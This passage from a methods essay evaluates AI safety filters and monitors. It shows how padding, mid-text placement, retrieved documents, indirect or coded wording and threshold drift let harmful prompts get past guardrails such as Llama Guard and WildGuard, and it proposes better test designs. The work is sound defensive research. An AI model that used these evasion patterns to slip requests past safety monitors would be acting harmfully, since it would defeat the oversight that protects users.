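Padding a harmful passage makes the text longer and lowers its harmful share, so the main test doesn't show which change causes the misses. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a second set of 8,800 texts with no filler, repeating each harmful passage until it reached the target length. The harmful share stays at 100%, even when a 40-word passage is repeated about 819 times to reach 32,768 words.

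| Average recall | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the harmful passage only | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

(The first row starts at 76.0% instead of 73.1% because it matches the average without the two loose Qwen3Guard modes.)

In the bottom row, the harmful share stays fixed while length grows. Recall still fell by 18 points, so length causes some misses even when every word belongs to a harmful passage. The team suggests context window limits as one reason. Each column compares filler with copies at the same length. Recall differs by 9 points at 256 words and by 42 points at 32,768. Length alone can't account for most of the misses, because filters caught two thirds of equally long texts that had no filler.

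The team concludes that dilution, the fall in harmful share, is the main cause. The control is less direct evidence for this than it seems, because replacing filler with copies changes several things at once, any of which could raise recall. The filter gets hundreds of chances to detect the harm instead of one. Harmful words appear at the start, middle and end, so position no longer matters. The text also contains no ordinary prose that might make it look harmless.

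The control also has no harmless version. A filter might flag 800 copies of any text simply because the repetition is unusual. If the same filters also flagged 800 copies of a harmless question, the 67.5% would partly reflect the repetition. Testing the filters on repeated harmless passages would easily show whether this happens.

We also can't divide the 51-point loss into 18 points for length and 33 for dilution, because the two effects may not simply add up. Length might cause a larger loss when the harmful passage is a small part of the text. A stronger design would vary the two independently, for example by filling 10% of the text with different harmful passages at every length.

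The paper also groups the padded texts by how much of the text the harmful passage takes up. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the passage made up at least half the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. This mostly repeats the evidence on length, because a tiny share in padded texts almost always means a long text. Comparing short and long harmful passages in texts from the same length bin would be more informative.

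### A second test with retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to study padding in a more natural setting. It adds five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and tests three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models as filters.

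The main measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the verdict changes when the documents are added. It can be calculated without labels, but it includes corrections as well as new errors. On average, 10.9% of verdicts on the harmful queries flipped, with individual filters ranging from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful queries that the filters missed rose by about 7 percentage points.

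One document caused most of the flips, and going up to ten added few. She et al. conclude that the amount of text probably isn't the main cause. At first sight, this also counts against dilution. Each document has at least 1,000 characters, or very roughly 170 words, so a 20-word query would be about 11% of a text with one document and 1% of a text with ten. If recall depended on the harmful share of the text, it should have fallen further as documents were added.

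In at least two filters, new errors made up a larger share of flips as inputs got longer, which the flip rate alone doesn't show. Between one document and ten, that share rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. Recall stays the same when new errors and corrections are equal in number, but it falls when errors outnumber corrections, even if the total number of flips is unchanged. The two teams' results are therefore closer than the flip rates suggest, and anyone who uses flip rate on labelled prompts should report new errors and corrections separately.

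The team also tested 1,569 harmless queries. About 14% of the verdicts on these flipped, but only a third of the flips introduced errors, so false alarms went down. Encyclopedia text pushed filters towards "harmless" whatever the query was, as in eleven of the fifteen configurations above. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, report that existing filters also get worse on long responses, which they attribute partly to weak resistance to irrelevant context.

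### Where the harmful passage sits

Filters caught harmful passages more often at the very start or end of a text than in between. For prompts in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the difference grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For responses, it grew from zero to 18 points over the same range.

Filters detected harm more easily at the start or end of a prompt, but in responses mainly at the start. The team thinks this comes from the input format, with filters checking both ends of a user's message for instructions but mostly the opening of an assistant's reply.

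Placing the passage at the very end no longer helped at 32,768 words, where recall for those prompts was 31%, down from 55% at 16,384 words. Unreadable outputs were common at the longer length, and some texts exceeded the filter's context window, so the drop may have little to do with position.

Measured recall depends heavily on where a test places the harmful request. People who paste in a document often put their request after it, and a test that copies this layout would show higher recall than one that puts the request in the middle. For three filters (NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard), recall differed by 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle at 8,192 and 16,384 words, enough that the choice of position could decide whether a tester concludes the filter works. A tester should spread passages over all five positions, report recall for each, and give most weight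 to the positions that occur in the operator's own traffic.

### What the filler is about

Chen and colleagues found that filters caught more harmful prompts when the filler was on a related subject than when it was unrelated. Averaged across filters, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related filler at all eight lengths. This is surprising, because one would expect a harmful question about poisons to stand out less in an article on toxicology than in one on football. They suggest that filler on a risky subject makes the filters more sensitive to risk. Only gpt-oss-safeguard had clearly lower recall with related filler.

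She and colleagues found that random documents disturbed Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models less than related ones did, but disturbed Llama Guard 4 more. The two studies' results match for Llama Guard 4 and the gpt-oss family but conflict for Llama Guard 3, which might be because one study chose related text by similar meaning and the other by shared keywords. In the published results, topic matters far less than length or position.

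The kind of filler text matters more. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on six filters, using real conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia as filler.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 | Recall, 32,768 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | 41 |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 35 |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | 33 |

Recall fell substantially with every filler, so the problem isn't limited to English encyclopedia text, but the size of the drop varied. With English Wikipedia, recall for the same six filters fell from 79% to 29%. Code reduced recall the least at every length, perhaps because an English request looks so different from the code around it.

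These figures are rough because there are only about 50 harmful passages per length. One passage changes a single filter's result by 2 points, and chance could move an average by 5 points or more. The gap between conversation and English Wikipedia could easily be noise. The 22-point gap between code and conversation at 32,768 words is harder to attribute to chance, because the three fillers surround the same passages.

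### Padded prompts and long requests

A short harmful passage padded with unrelated text differs from a long harmful request, and the padding can change the meaning of the text even though the original label is kept. A request for help with a crime remains a request wherever it appears, but a hateful sentence between two encyclopedia articles could look like a quotation, and a reader might no longer call the whole text harmful. If so, some of the recorded misses are disagreements about the label rather than clear filter errors. Asking people to relabel a sample of the longest texts would show how many.

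*AprielGuard* describes a test with more realistic documents. Its developers wrote harmful material into incident reports, conversations and similar texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, keeping each document coherent and varying where the harm appeared. Their filter, trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, caught 96% of the harmful texts with 1% false alarms. When set to write out its reasoning, it caught only 78%.

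The 96% is far above any result at similar lengths in the table of fifteen configurations. The long training sequences may explain the gap, but the inserted passages may also have been easier to spot than typical harmful prompts, since the same filter had a recall of 89% on public safety benchmarks. The developers made the 282 texts themselves, ran no other filter on them and didn't test short versions. Running Llama Guard 3 on those texts would help to show which explanation is right.

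Harm in naturally long prompts can also be spread out. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* separated harmful from harmless long prompts in Aegis 2.0 using the first, the middle or the last 256 tokens alone, with an AUROC of about 0.81 or higher each time. A filter that misses one harmful sentence in 4,000 words of Wikipedia might still catch prompts like these, because the harm appears in many places. By contrast, the conversation about moving house has no single harmful passage to put in filler, so a filter could pass every padded test and still miss it.

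## Testing subtle harm separately from length

A test of subtlety keeps length constant and varies how openly the text shows the harm. This is harder to set up than a padding test because someone has to judge how subtle each text is, whereas a program can count words.

### Three ways to grade subtlety

The simplest method is to have annotators label harmful texts as explicit or implicit, and then compare a filter's recall on the two groups. This works with existing datasets, but the two groups usually differ in other ways. If the implicit texts are mostly about immigration and the explicit ones are mostly personal insults, lower recall on the implicit group could be due to the topic.

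Testers can vary subtlety while keeping the topic the same by rewording one request into several versions, ranging from indirect to blunt. But a filter may also respond to the style of whoever writes the versions, often a language model.

Testers can also collect prompts that look safe but lead another model to produce harmful output, and define those as subtle. Whether a prompt qualifies then depends on the model that answers it, so a prompt could stop qualifying when a developer updates that model.

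These methods can classify the same prompt differently. An example is the question about which evenings a particular neighbour walks home alone. One annotator might label it as implicit harm and another as harmless. In a set of rewordings, it could be the indirect version of a request for help with stalking. The third kind of collection would include it only if a model replied with advice on watching the neighbour.

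### Explicit and implicit sentences in longer inputs

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) varied both subtlety and length. It used three datasets of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. About 87% of the hateful sentences are implicit, compared with about 35% of the offensive and toxic ones.

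They tested three general language models, not dedicated filters, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They gave each model a definition of the harm and a few examples, and first asked it to classify one sentence at a time as harmful or not.

| Dataset | Model | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | Gap in points | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Llama 3 | 95.9% | 87.7% | 8.2 | 60% |
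| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 88.5% | 68.6% | 19.9 | 30% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 97.7% | 88.6% | 9.1 | 59% |
| Offensive | Llama 3 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 13.4 | 58% |
| Offensive | Qwen2.5 | 86.6% | 59.1% | 27.5 | 31% |
| Offensive | Mistral | 90.5% | 72.4% | 18.1 | 46% |
| Toxic | Llama 3 | 99.5% | 96.6% | 2.9 | 31% |
| Toxic | Qwen2.5 | 98.2% | 87.9% | 10.2 | 13% |
| Toxic | Mistral | 98.8% | 95.1% | 3.7 | 31% |

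(The paper doesn't print the false alarm rates, but they follow from its other figures because each test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences.)

Every model missed more implicit sentences than explicit ones, by an average of 12.5 points. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap on every dataset, but also by far the fewest false alarms. Llama 3 flagged 60% of the harmless sentences in the hate speech data, and a model that flags most sentences of any kind has little room for a gap. The gaps therefore fairly compare how well models detect subtle harm only when their false alarm rates are similar.

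A filter's recall can also differ between two datasets just because one contains more subtle harm. Qwen2.5's recall was 70.5% on all the hateful sentences, most of which are implicit, and 78.8% on a version that appears to contain equal numbers of explicit and implicit examples. For offensive language, where most examples are explicit, the same change lowered its recall from 77.3% to 72.9%.

To make the longer inputs, the researchers drew harmful and harmless sentences at random and shuffled them into a numbered list. They then asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the tokens. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences. They also tested Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which have larger context windows, on lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

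Recall fell as the lists got longer and rose as the harmful share increased. In a separate test, both recall and precision fell when the researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. The models still flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but more of the flagged sentences were harmless. So a model can estimate how much of a text is harmful without correctly identifying which sentences are harmful.

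At 1,500 tokens, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third. Chen and colleagues found higher recall at the end of a prompt than in the middle, but their filters classified each text as a whole instead of picking out harmful sentences.

The researchers compared explicit with implicit harm at only one length, 1,500 tokens, using lists of about 50 sentences, of which 25%, or about 12, were harmful. All three models found explicitly harmful sentences more reliably than implicitly harmful ones. When a list contained both types, the results were close to the average of the two, so including explicit sentences doesn't seem to have made the models miss more of the implicit ones. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact numbers.

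We therefore can't tell from the study whether the gap between explicit and implicit harm widens with length. Comparing the 1,500-token lists with the single sentences wouldn't show this, because the task also changed from answering yes or no to listing numbers. Comparing explicit and implicit harm at all four lengths would have answered the question for these models.

The results also may not apply directly to filters. The models were instructed to leave out a sentence if unsure, which probably lowered recall more on implicit harm than on explicit harm. The lowest harmful share was 5%, far higher than in Chen and colleagues' longest padded texts. And because the sentences were unrelated, a model never had to combine two of them to recognise the harm, whereas it would in the conversation about moving house.

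### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each in three versions that differ only in wording. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version adds charged words or spells out the bad intent.

Claude Opus 5, a language model, rated how explicit each original request was on a scale from 1 to 10. It assigned the request to one of the three levels and wrote versions of it for the other two. Two language models then checked that all three versions were requests for the same thing and that the scores rose by at least two points from one level to the next. The average scores for the three levels were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1.

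Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, and used the same threshold for all three levels. The last three filters in the table use the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model that answers the requests. Two are probes. The third, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

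| Filter | Recall, indirect | Recall, direct | Recall, blunt | AUROC, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 0.83 |
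| Average | 43% | 82% | 93% | 0.86 |

On average, recall fell from 93% on blunt requests to 43% on indirect ones. gpt-oss-safeguard caught the fewest blunt requests but the most indirect ones. Its figures are less certain than the others' because its scores cluster so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne therefore used the majority verdict of three runs.

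The median length is 46 tokens for indirect requests, 20 for direct ones and 32 for blunt ones. Every filter caught more of the blunt requests than the direct ones, even though the blunt ones are longer, so length can't explain the whole pattern. It could still account for part of the drop in recall on indirect requests, where the extra words may also make the harmful part a smaller share of the prompt. Karne has released the requests and the filters' scores, so a tester could check this by comparing recall on indirect requests of different lengths.

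The indirect and blunt versions also differ in who wrote them. Only 14 of the original requests were indirect, so the language model wrote 98% of the indirect versions but only about half of the blunt ones. If filters are less likely to flag a language model's polished style, that style would account for some of the drop. Comparing original blunt requests with rewritten blunt ones would help show how much.

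Gemma's answers are evidence against the possible objection that indirect requests are milder and that a filter is right to let them through. Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their blunt versions, 71 in their direct versions and 340 in their indirect versions. Of the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 297 (86%) got an answer that two automated graders both rated harmful. Human annotators read 200 of these answers next to the original request and rated nearly all of them harmful.

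The filters were more likely to miss requests that Gemma answered than those it refused. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those Gemma refused but 4% of those Gemma answered. For WildGuard, the figures were 63% and 47%. A filter's overall recall on subtle requests can therefore overstate the protection it adds, since the model would have refused some of the caught requests anyway.

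### Choosing harmless prompts for the comparison

Indirect wording makes filters less likely to flag harmless prompts too. When Karne reworded 2,000 harmless prompts indirectly, Qwen3Guard's false alarm rate fell from 1.4% to 0.6%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. A threshold set on indirect harmless prompts would therefore be lower and would catch somewhat more of the indirect harmful ones.

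A test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, added such requests to a set of reworded prompts. Without these harmless requests, a filter that reacts only to alarming words could seem to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

WildGuard's AUROC of 0.96 on indirect requests may also partly reflect differences in topic, because the harmless prompts in that comparison are ordinary chatbot requests, mostly about unrelated subjects. *AERIC* (2026) tested filters on two datasets of replies where the harm is often implicit and the safe replies are of the same kind. WildGuard's AUROC was 0.69 and 0.68 on these datasets. ShieldGemma's was 0.49 and 0.37, so on the second dataset it usually gave the safe reply the higher harm score. These are replies instead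 of prompts, which could explain part of the difference. But Mishra and colleagues also cite a study in which the AUROC of probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless requests were about the same topics.

A quick way to check a supposedly subtle test set is to train a classifier that only counts words and test it on new examples. Mishra and colleagues used one as a baseline on their reworded prompts, and it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones better than the original version of Latent Guard did for all 15 models they tested. If counting words is enough to separate the two groups, the test set contains vocabulary clues, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a filter detects implied meaning.

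### Short prompts that look safe

Subtle prompts don't have to be long. In a public contest in 2023, people tried to find prompts that looked safe but made image generators produce unsafe pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the 1,518 prompt-image pairs that 88 participants submitted. The prompts had a median length of 8 words, a mean of 16.5 and a maximum of 108. They are about as short as the prompts in XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests, two of the shortest test sets in the length audit above. But people often write short prompts for image generators, so subtle requests to a chatbot may well be longer.

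Five professional raters judged each pair. The researchers counted a prompt as safe if at least three raters rated it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. They also ran five of their own text classifiers on the prompts and counted a prompt as flagged if any classifier gave it a high probability of harm.

| | Classifiers flag it | Classifiers pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: unsafe | 14.8% | 32.8% |
| Raters: safe | 8.6% | 43.9% |

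Participants were looking for prompts that seemed safe, but the raters judged almost half of the prompts unsafe. The classifiers caught only 31% of the unsafe prompts and flagged about 16% of the prompts that the raters considered safe.

Two publicly available classifiers did no better overall. Perspective API, which Google built to detect toxic comments, flagged almost nothing and caught less than 1% of the unsafe prompts. A classifier for inappropriate text caught 61% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 48% of the safe ones. It caught twice as many unsafe prompts as the researchers' classifiers but raised three times as many false alarms.

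Recall also depended on the type of subtlety. The researchers' classifiers caught 55% of the unsafe prompts that contained sensitive terms such as nationalities or religions, but only 9% of those that used coded language.

These figures shouldn't be read as estimates for subtle prompts in general, because the contest selected prompts that had already got past some filters. Participants could submit a prompt only if it had produced a picture, and some of the image generators' services had their own filters.

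The contest also produced prompts that no text filter could reasonably be expected to catch. When raters and classifiers both labeled a prompt safe, raters still judged the picture unsafe in 64% of cases. In some of these cases, the image generator may have added nudity or violence to an innocent request, and another generator might have drawn a harmless picture. A tester who counts such prompts as misses is measuring the image generator as well as the filter. A fairer test of the filter would use only prompts that people judge unsafe from the text alone.

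### When annotators disagree

All three methods depend on human judgement, and people often disagree about subtle harm. In the contest, Quaye and colleagues included some pairs with known answers to check the raters' work. Raters gave the expected answer 92% of the time for pictures but only 82% for prompts. Participants said 147 of their submissions used coded language, while at least three of the five raters saw it in 336.

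The pictures may also have affected how the contest's raters judged the prompts, because raters judged the picture first and it was still on the screen when they judged the prompt. A bloody picture might make an innocent prompt seem suspicious. A text classifier processes only the prompt, so some of its apparent misses could be prompts that raters would have called safe if they hadn't seen the picture.

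Karne had two annotators compare the three versions of 100 requests, shown side by side in random order. They judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33% of cases, when guessing would give 17%.

This means each annotator correctly identified the indirect version but swapped the other two in 50 of the 100 cases. The annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing. They often thought the direct version stated the harmful aim more openly than the blunt one. The study is therefore best read as a comparison of two levels, indirect and not indirect. Most filters still caught clearly more of the blunt requests than of the direct ones, which suggests that they respond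 to something other than what the annotators considered explicit, possibly charged vocabulary.

Annotators can recognise the intent of an indirect request more easily when they see the versions side by side, but a filter receives only one version. A tester would need to show each annotator just one version of each request to find out whether a reader could infer the harm from the indirect version alone. If most annotators then call an indirect request harmless, the operator has to decide whether the filter should flag it.

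Annotator disagreement can also create a recall gap by itself. In an invented example, 3 of 100 explicit prompts labelled harmful are really harmless, as are 15 of 100 subtle ones. A perfect filter would score 97% recall on the explicit prompts and 85% on the subtle ones. The wrong labels alone cause this 12-point gap, which is about as large as the average gap between explicit and implicit sentences in the table above. To check for this, the tester should keep every annotator's vote and report recall separately for prompts that all annotators called harmful and those that only a majority did.

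### Combining length and subtlety in one test

To find out whether subtle harm gets even harder to detect in long prompts, a tester needs to measure recall on harmful prompts that are short and obvious, short and subtle, long and obvious, and long and subtle. But Karne tested only fairly short prompts, as did Quaye and colleagues, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser changed the task along with the length.

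Suppose a tester runs a filter on 200 harmful prompts of each kind and gets these results, which are invented.

| | Explicit harm | Subtle harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Long | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

$$I = (R_{\text{long, explicit}} - R_{\text{long, subtle}}) - (R_{\text{short, explicit}} - R_{\text{short, subtle}})$$

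Here $R$ is the recall for each kind of prompt, and $I$ is 50 − 30 = 20 points. Subtlety lowers recall by 30 points in short prompts, and length lowers it by 20 points for explicit harm. If the two effects added up, recall on long, subtle prompts would be 90 − 30 − 20 = 40%. It is 20%, so the combination lowers recall by another 20 points.

An interaction of zero would mean that subtlety lowers the filter's detection rate by the same number of points at both lengths. The filter could still be very poor at detecting long, subtle harm, because the drops from length and subtlety would add together.

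The interaction is less certain than any of the four recall figures because it combines the errors in all of them. With 200 separate prompts of each kind, its standard error in this example is about 6 points, compared with 2 to 3.5 points for each recall figure.

A negative interaction can be misleading. If the filter caught 8% of long explicit prompts and 3% of long subtle ones, the gap at that length would be 5 points and the interaction −25. The gap would be small because the filter was missing almost everything, as WildGuard did at 32,768 words, not because subtle harm had become easier to detect in long prompts. A tester should choose a length at which the filter still catches a good share of explicit harm, such as 1,024 words for WildGuard.

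The result can also depend on the scale. Suppose another filter's recall is 98% on short explicit prompts, 85% on short subtle ones, 60% on long explicit ones and 35% on long subtle ones. The gap between explicit and subtle prompts grows from 13 percentage points for short prompts to 25 for long ones. But it shrinks when measured in odds, the number of prompts caught for each one missed. Subtlety divides the odds by about 8.6 for short prompts and about 2.8 for long ones. Percentage points are more useful to an operator because they show how many more harmful prompts get through. Anyone who claims that length makes a filter worse at understanding subtle harm should show that the gap widens on both scales, as it does in the first example.

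The easiest way to make the test prompts is to start with pairs of direct and indirect requests, like Karne's. The tester should edit them until both versions in a pair are about the same length, because otherwise the indirect version will also take up a larger share of the padded text. The tester then inserts each version into the same filler at the same position. The tester should do the same with direct and indirect versions of harmless requests, to measure the false alarm rate for every combination.

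Padding a prompt still leaves the subtle request in one place. To test harm that is spread over a long conversation, a tester can make all four prompts from a single case. The conversation about moving house is the long, subtle prompt. It becomes explicit, and hardly longer, if the tester adds one message in which the writer says they want to find someone who is avoiding them. A summary of the original conversation in a few sentences is the short, subtle prompt, and the same summary with the aim stated is the short, explicit one.

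Annotators should then judge the original conversation both as a whole and message by message. If they find only the whole harmful, a filter has to connect several messages to catch it. If they find any message harmful by itself, the case is closer to a padded prompt, and the tester should report it separately.

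## Choosing thresholds, test sets and sample sizes

The length gap is a filter's recall on short prompts minus its recall on long ones at the same false alarm rate:

$$G(f) = R_{\text{short}}(f) - R_{\text{long}}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the false alarm rate, say 5%. $R_{\text{short}}(f)$ is recall on short harmful prompts at the threshold that flags 5% of short harmless ones, and $R_{\text{long}}(f)$ is the same measure for long prompts. To measure a subtlety gap instead, a tester replaces the short prompts with explicit ones and the long prompts with subtle ones.

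### Why the false alarm rates have to match

Comparing two filters' recall at different false alarm rates can rank them in the wrong order. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared a probe with Llama Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreak prompts. At its default threshold the probe caught 71.2% and Prompt Guard caught 48.5%, but the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and Prompt Guard only 0.4%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until the probe also flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

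The same problem affects comparisons between lengths. Chen and colleagues ran each filter at a fixed setting, so both recall and false alarms changed with length. For the written-verdict Qwen3Guard in strict mode, recall fell by 54 points between 256 and 32,768 words, but the false alarm rate also fell, from 15% to 5%. Drawing a straight line between its strict and loose results at 256 words gives an estimated recall of about 60% at a 5% false alarm rate. That is about 26 points above its recall on the longest texts, or about half the published drop. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because recall usually rises fastest at low false alarm rates, so a straight line underestimates recall at 256 words.

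Recall and the false-alarm rate both fell in eleven of the fifteen configurations, so for those filters the drop in recall overstates the gap at a matched false-alarm rate. WildGuard's false-alarm rate rose, so its drop in recall understates how much worse it got.

### One threshold for all lengths, or one for each

A threshold that flags 1% of short harmless prompts may flag a different share of long ones, because scores may vary with prompt length. Suppose the scores of short harmless prompts follow a bell curve, so the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If long harmless prompts score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the threshold flags 9% of them. If they score one standard deviation lower, it flags 0.04%.

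Shifts of this size happen in practice. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the language model it reads was updated. Across 18 comparisons, the largest rise in the false alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In 57 of a set of 63 comparisons, the new average and spread of the scores for harmless prompts were enough to reproduce the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. The model update caused these shifts, not prompt length, but the same arithmetic applies to any shift in scores.

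One solution is to set a separate threshold for each length bin. The tester runs the filter on harmless prompts from that bin and sets the threshold so that the filter flags the target share of them. The invented figures below compare this method with using a single threshold.

| | Recall, short | False alarms, short | Recall, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (0.50) | 85% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
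| Threshold per bin (0.50 short, 0.35 long) | 85% | 5% | 65% | 5% |

With one threshold, recall is 35 points lower on long prompts. With a separate threshold for each bin, the matched gap is 20 points. The operator could recover 15 points by lowering the threshold for long texts, but this would cause more false alarms on them. No threshold would recover the other 20 points at that false alarm rate. A tester should report both rows, because the top one shows what an operator gets by installing the filter unchanged.

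Setting a threshold this way requires only harmless examples, but they must actually be harmless. Shire and Kim found that re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. When they contaminated a reference set of 1,000 prompts so that 1% were high-scoring harmful ones, the filter caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. An operator who sets a threshold from long documents that nobody has read could accidentally cause a milder version of this problem.

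Tuning by length may also help little once another remedy is in place. Chen and colleagues tested a method that splits long texts into pieces, using either a single piece size or a different size for each length bin. Varying the size raised the average score over five test sets only from 82.2 to 82.6. The gain may have been small because splitting already makes the filter's inputs similar in length.

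Some filters give only a verdict, not a score to set a threshold on. A tester can still report both recall and the false alarm rate for each bin. If long prompts have lower recall and more false alarms, the filter is clearly worse on them. If both rates are lower, the filter may only have a higher effective threshold for long prompts.

### When recall, F1 and AUROC mislead

A filter with high recall can still be unusable if it flags too many harmless prompts. In Fomin's tests, a manipulation filter from the company deepset caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

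F1 can differ between short and long prompts even when a filter's recall and false alarm rate are the same for both, because F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. For example, a filter might catch 80% of harmful prompts and flag 5% of harmless ones at every length. If half of the short prompts and a tenth of the long prompts are harmful, its F1 is 86% on the short prompts and 71% on the long ones.

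AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept. On Karne's graded rewordings, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests and still missed 55% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. A stable AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a gap in detection at an acceptable false alarm rate. A large fall in AUROC is more informative, because it means changing the threshold can't restore the filter's performance. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* found that one version's AUROC on Aegis 2.0 fell from 0.78 on short prompts to 0.59 on long ones.

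Testers should calculate AUROC separately within each length bin. A pooled figure also compares short harmful prompts with long harmless ones, so it can change just because scores depend on length.

It helps to report recall at several false alarm rates. Karne varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% to see whether a looser threshold would solve the problem. Even at 10%, the text filters on average let through more than a third of the requests that the main model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was softer.

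### Unreadable outputs need their own column

Suppose a filter judges 100 long harmful texts and 100 long harmless ones, with these invented results.

| | Verdict "harmful" | Verdict "harmless" | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless texts | 5 | 65 | 30 |

If the operator allows texts with unreadable verdicts, recall is 40% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Blocking them raises recall to 80% and the false alarm rate to 35%. If a tester excludes them from the calculation, recall is 67% and the false alarm rate is 7%.

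Chen and colleagues' rule, which counts every unreadable case as an error, would give 40% recall and 35% false alarms. No deployed system with a single rule would have both rates, because it would have to let unreadable cases through when the text was harmful and block them when it was harmless. With the three counts in separate columns, readers can calculate the rates for whichever rule they use.

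The column also helps to show why a filter failed. Chen and colleagues measured a recall of 10.6% for YuFeng-XGuard on 320 long attack prompts, mainly because 88.1% of its outputs were unreadable. It flagged about nine in ten of the prompts for which it gave a readable verdict.

A filter's output can be unreadable for different reasons. Fomin left out one set of instructions for using Llama as a filter because, on every adversarial input, the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Young found that in 13.6% of cases, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of judging it. A tester should read a sample of the unreadable outputs, since a cut-off verdict and an answer to a harmful request need different fixes.

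### How many prompts each bin needs

Suppose a filter catches 85% of 200 short harmful prompts and 65% of 200 long ones, a gap of 20 points. If the two sets contain different prompts, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recall figures and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of harmful prompts. This gives about 8 points, so the true gap is probably between 12 and 28. With 50 prompts per bin the margin is about 17 points, and the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 37. That is too wide to tell a minor weakness from a severe one.

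Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. To measure this gap to within 5 points, a tester would need about 550 harmful prompts in each bin. If only a tenth of a dataset is harmful, each bin would need about 5,500 prompts in total.

The thresholds also have sampling error, which the formula leaves out. If a tester uses 200 harmless prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, it depends on the two highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. Karne used 10,000 harmless prompts, which narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Few testers have that many long harmless texts, so a target of 5% is more realistic for long bins. With 200 texts, the true rate would then be between about 2.4% and 8.5%.

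Several versions of one prompt also don't count as independent prompts. Chen and colleagues' 2,200 harmful texts at each length are two versions each of 1,100 passages. If a filter usually classifies both versions the same way, the sampling error is close to that of 1,100 texts. Karne estimated sampling error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, and accounted for this problem by keeping all versions of a request together in each draw.

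### Paired versions need a paired test

In a padding test, the tester can run the same 200 harmful prompts with and without filler. The two recall figures are then correlated, because a prompt that is easy to catch without filler is often easy to catch with it. The margin formula above doesn't account for this, so its margin is usually too wide. The table splits the earlier example by what happened to each prompt.

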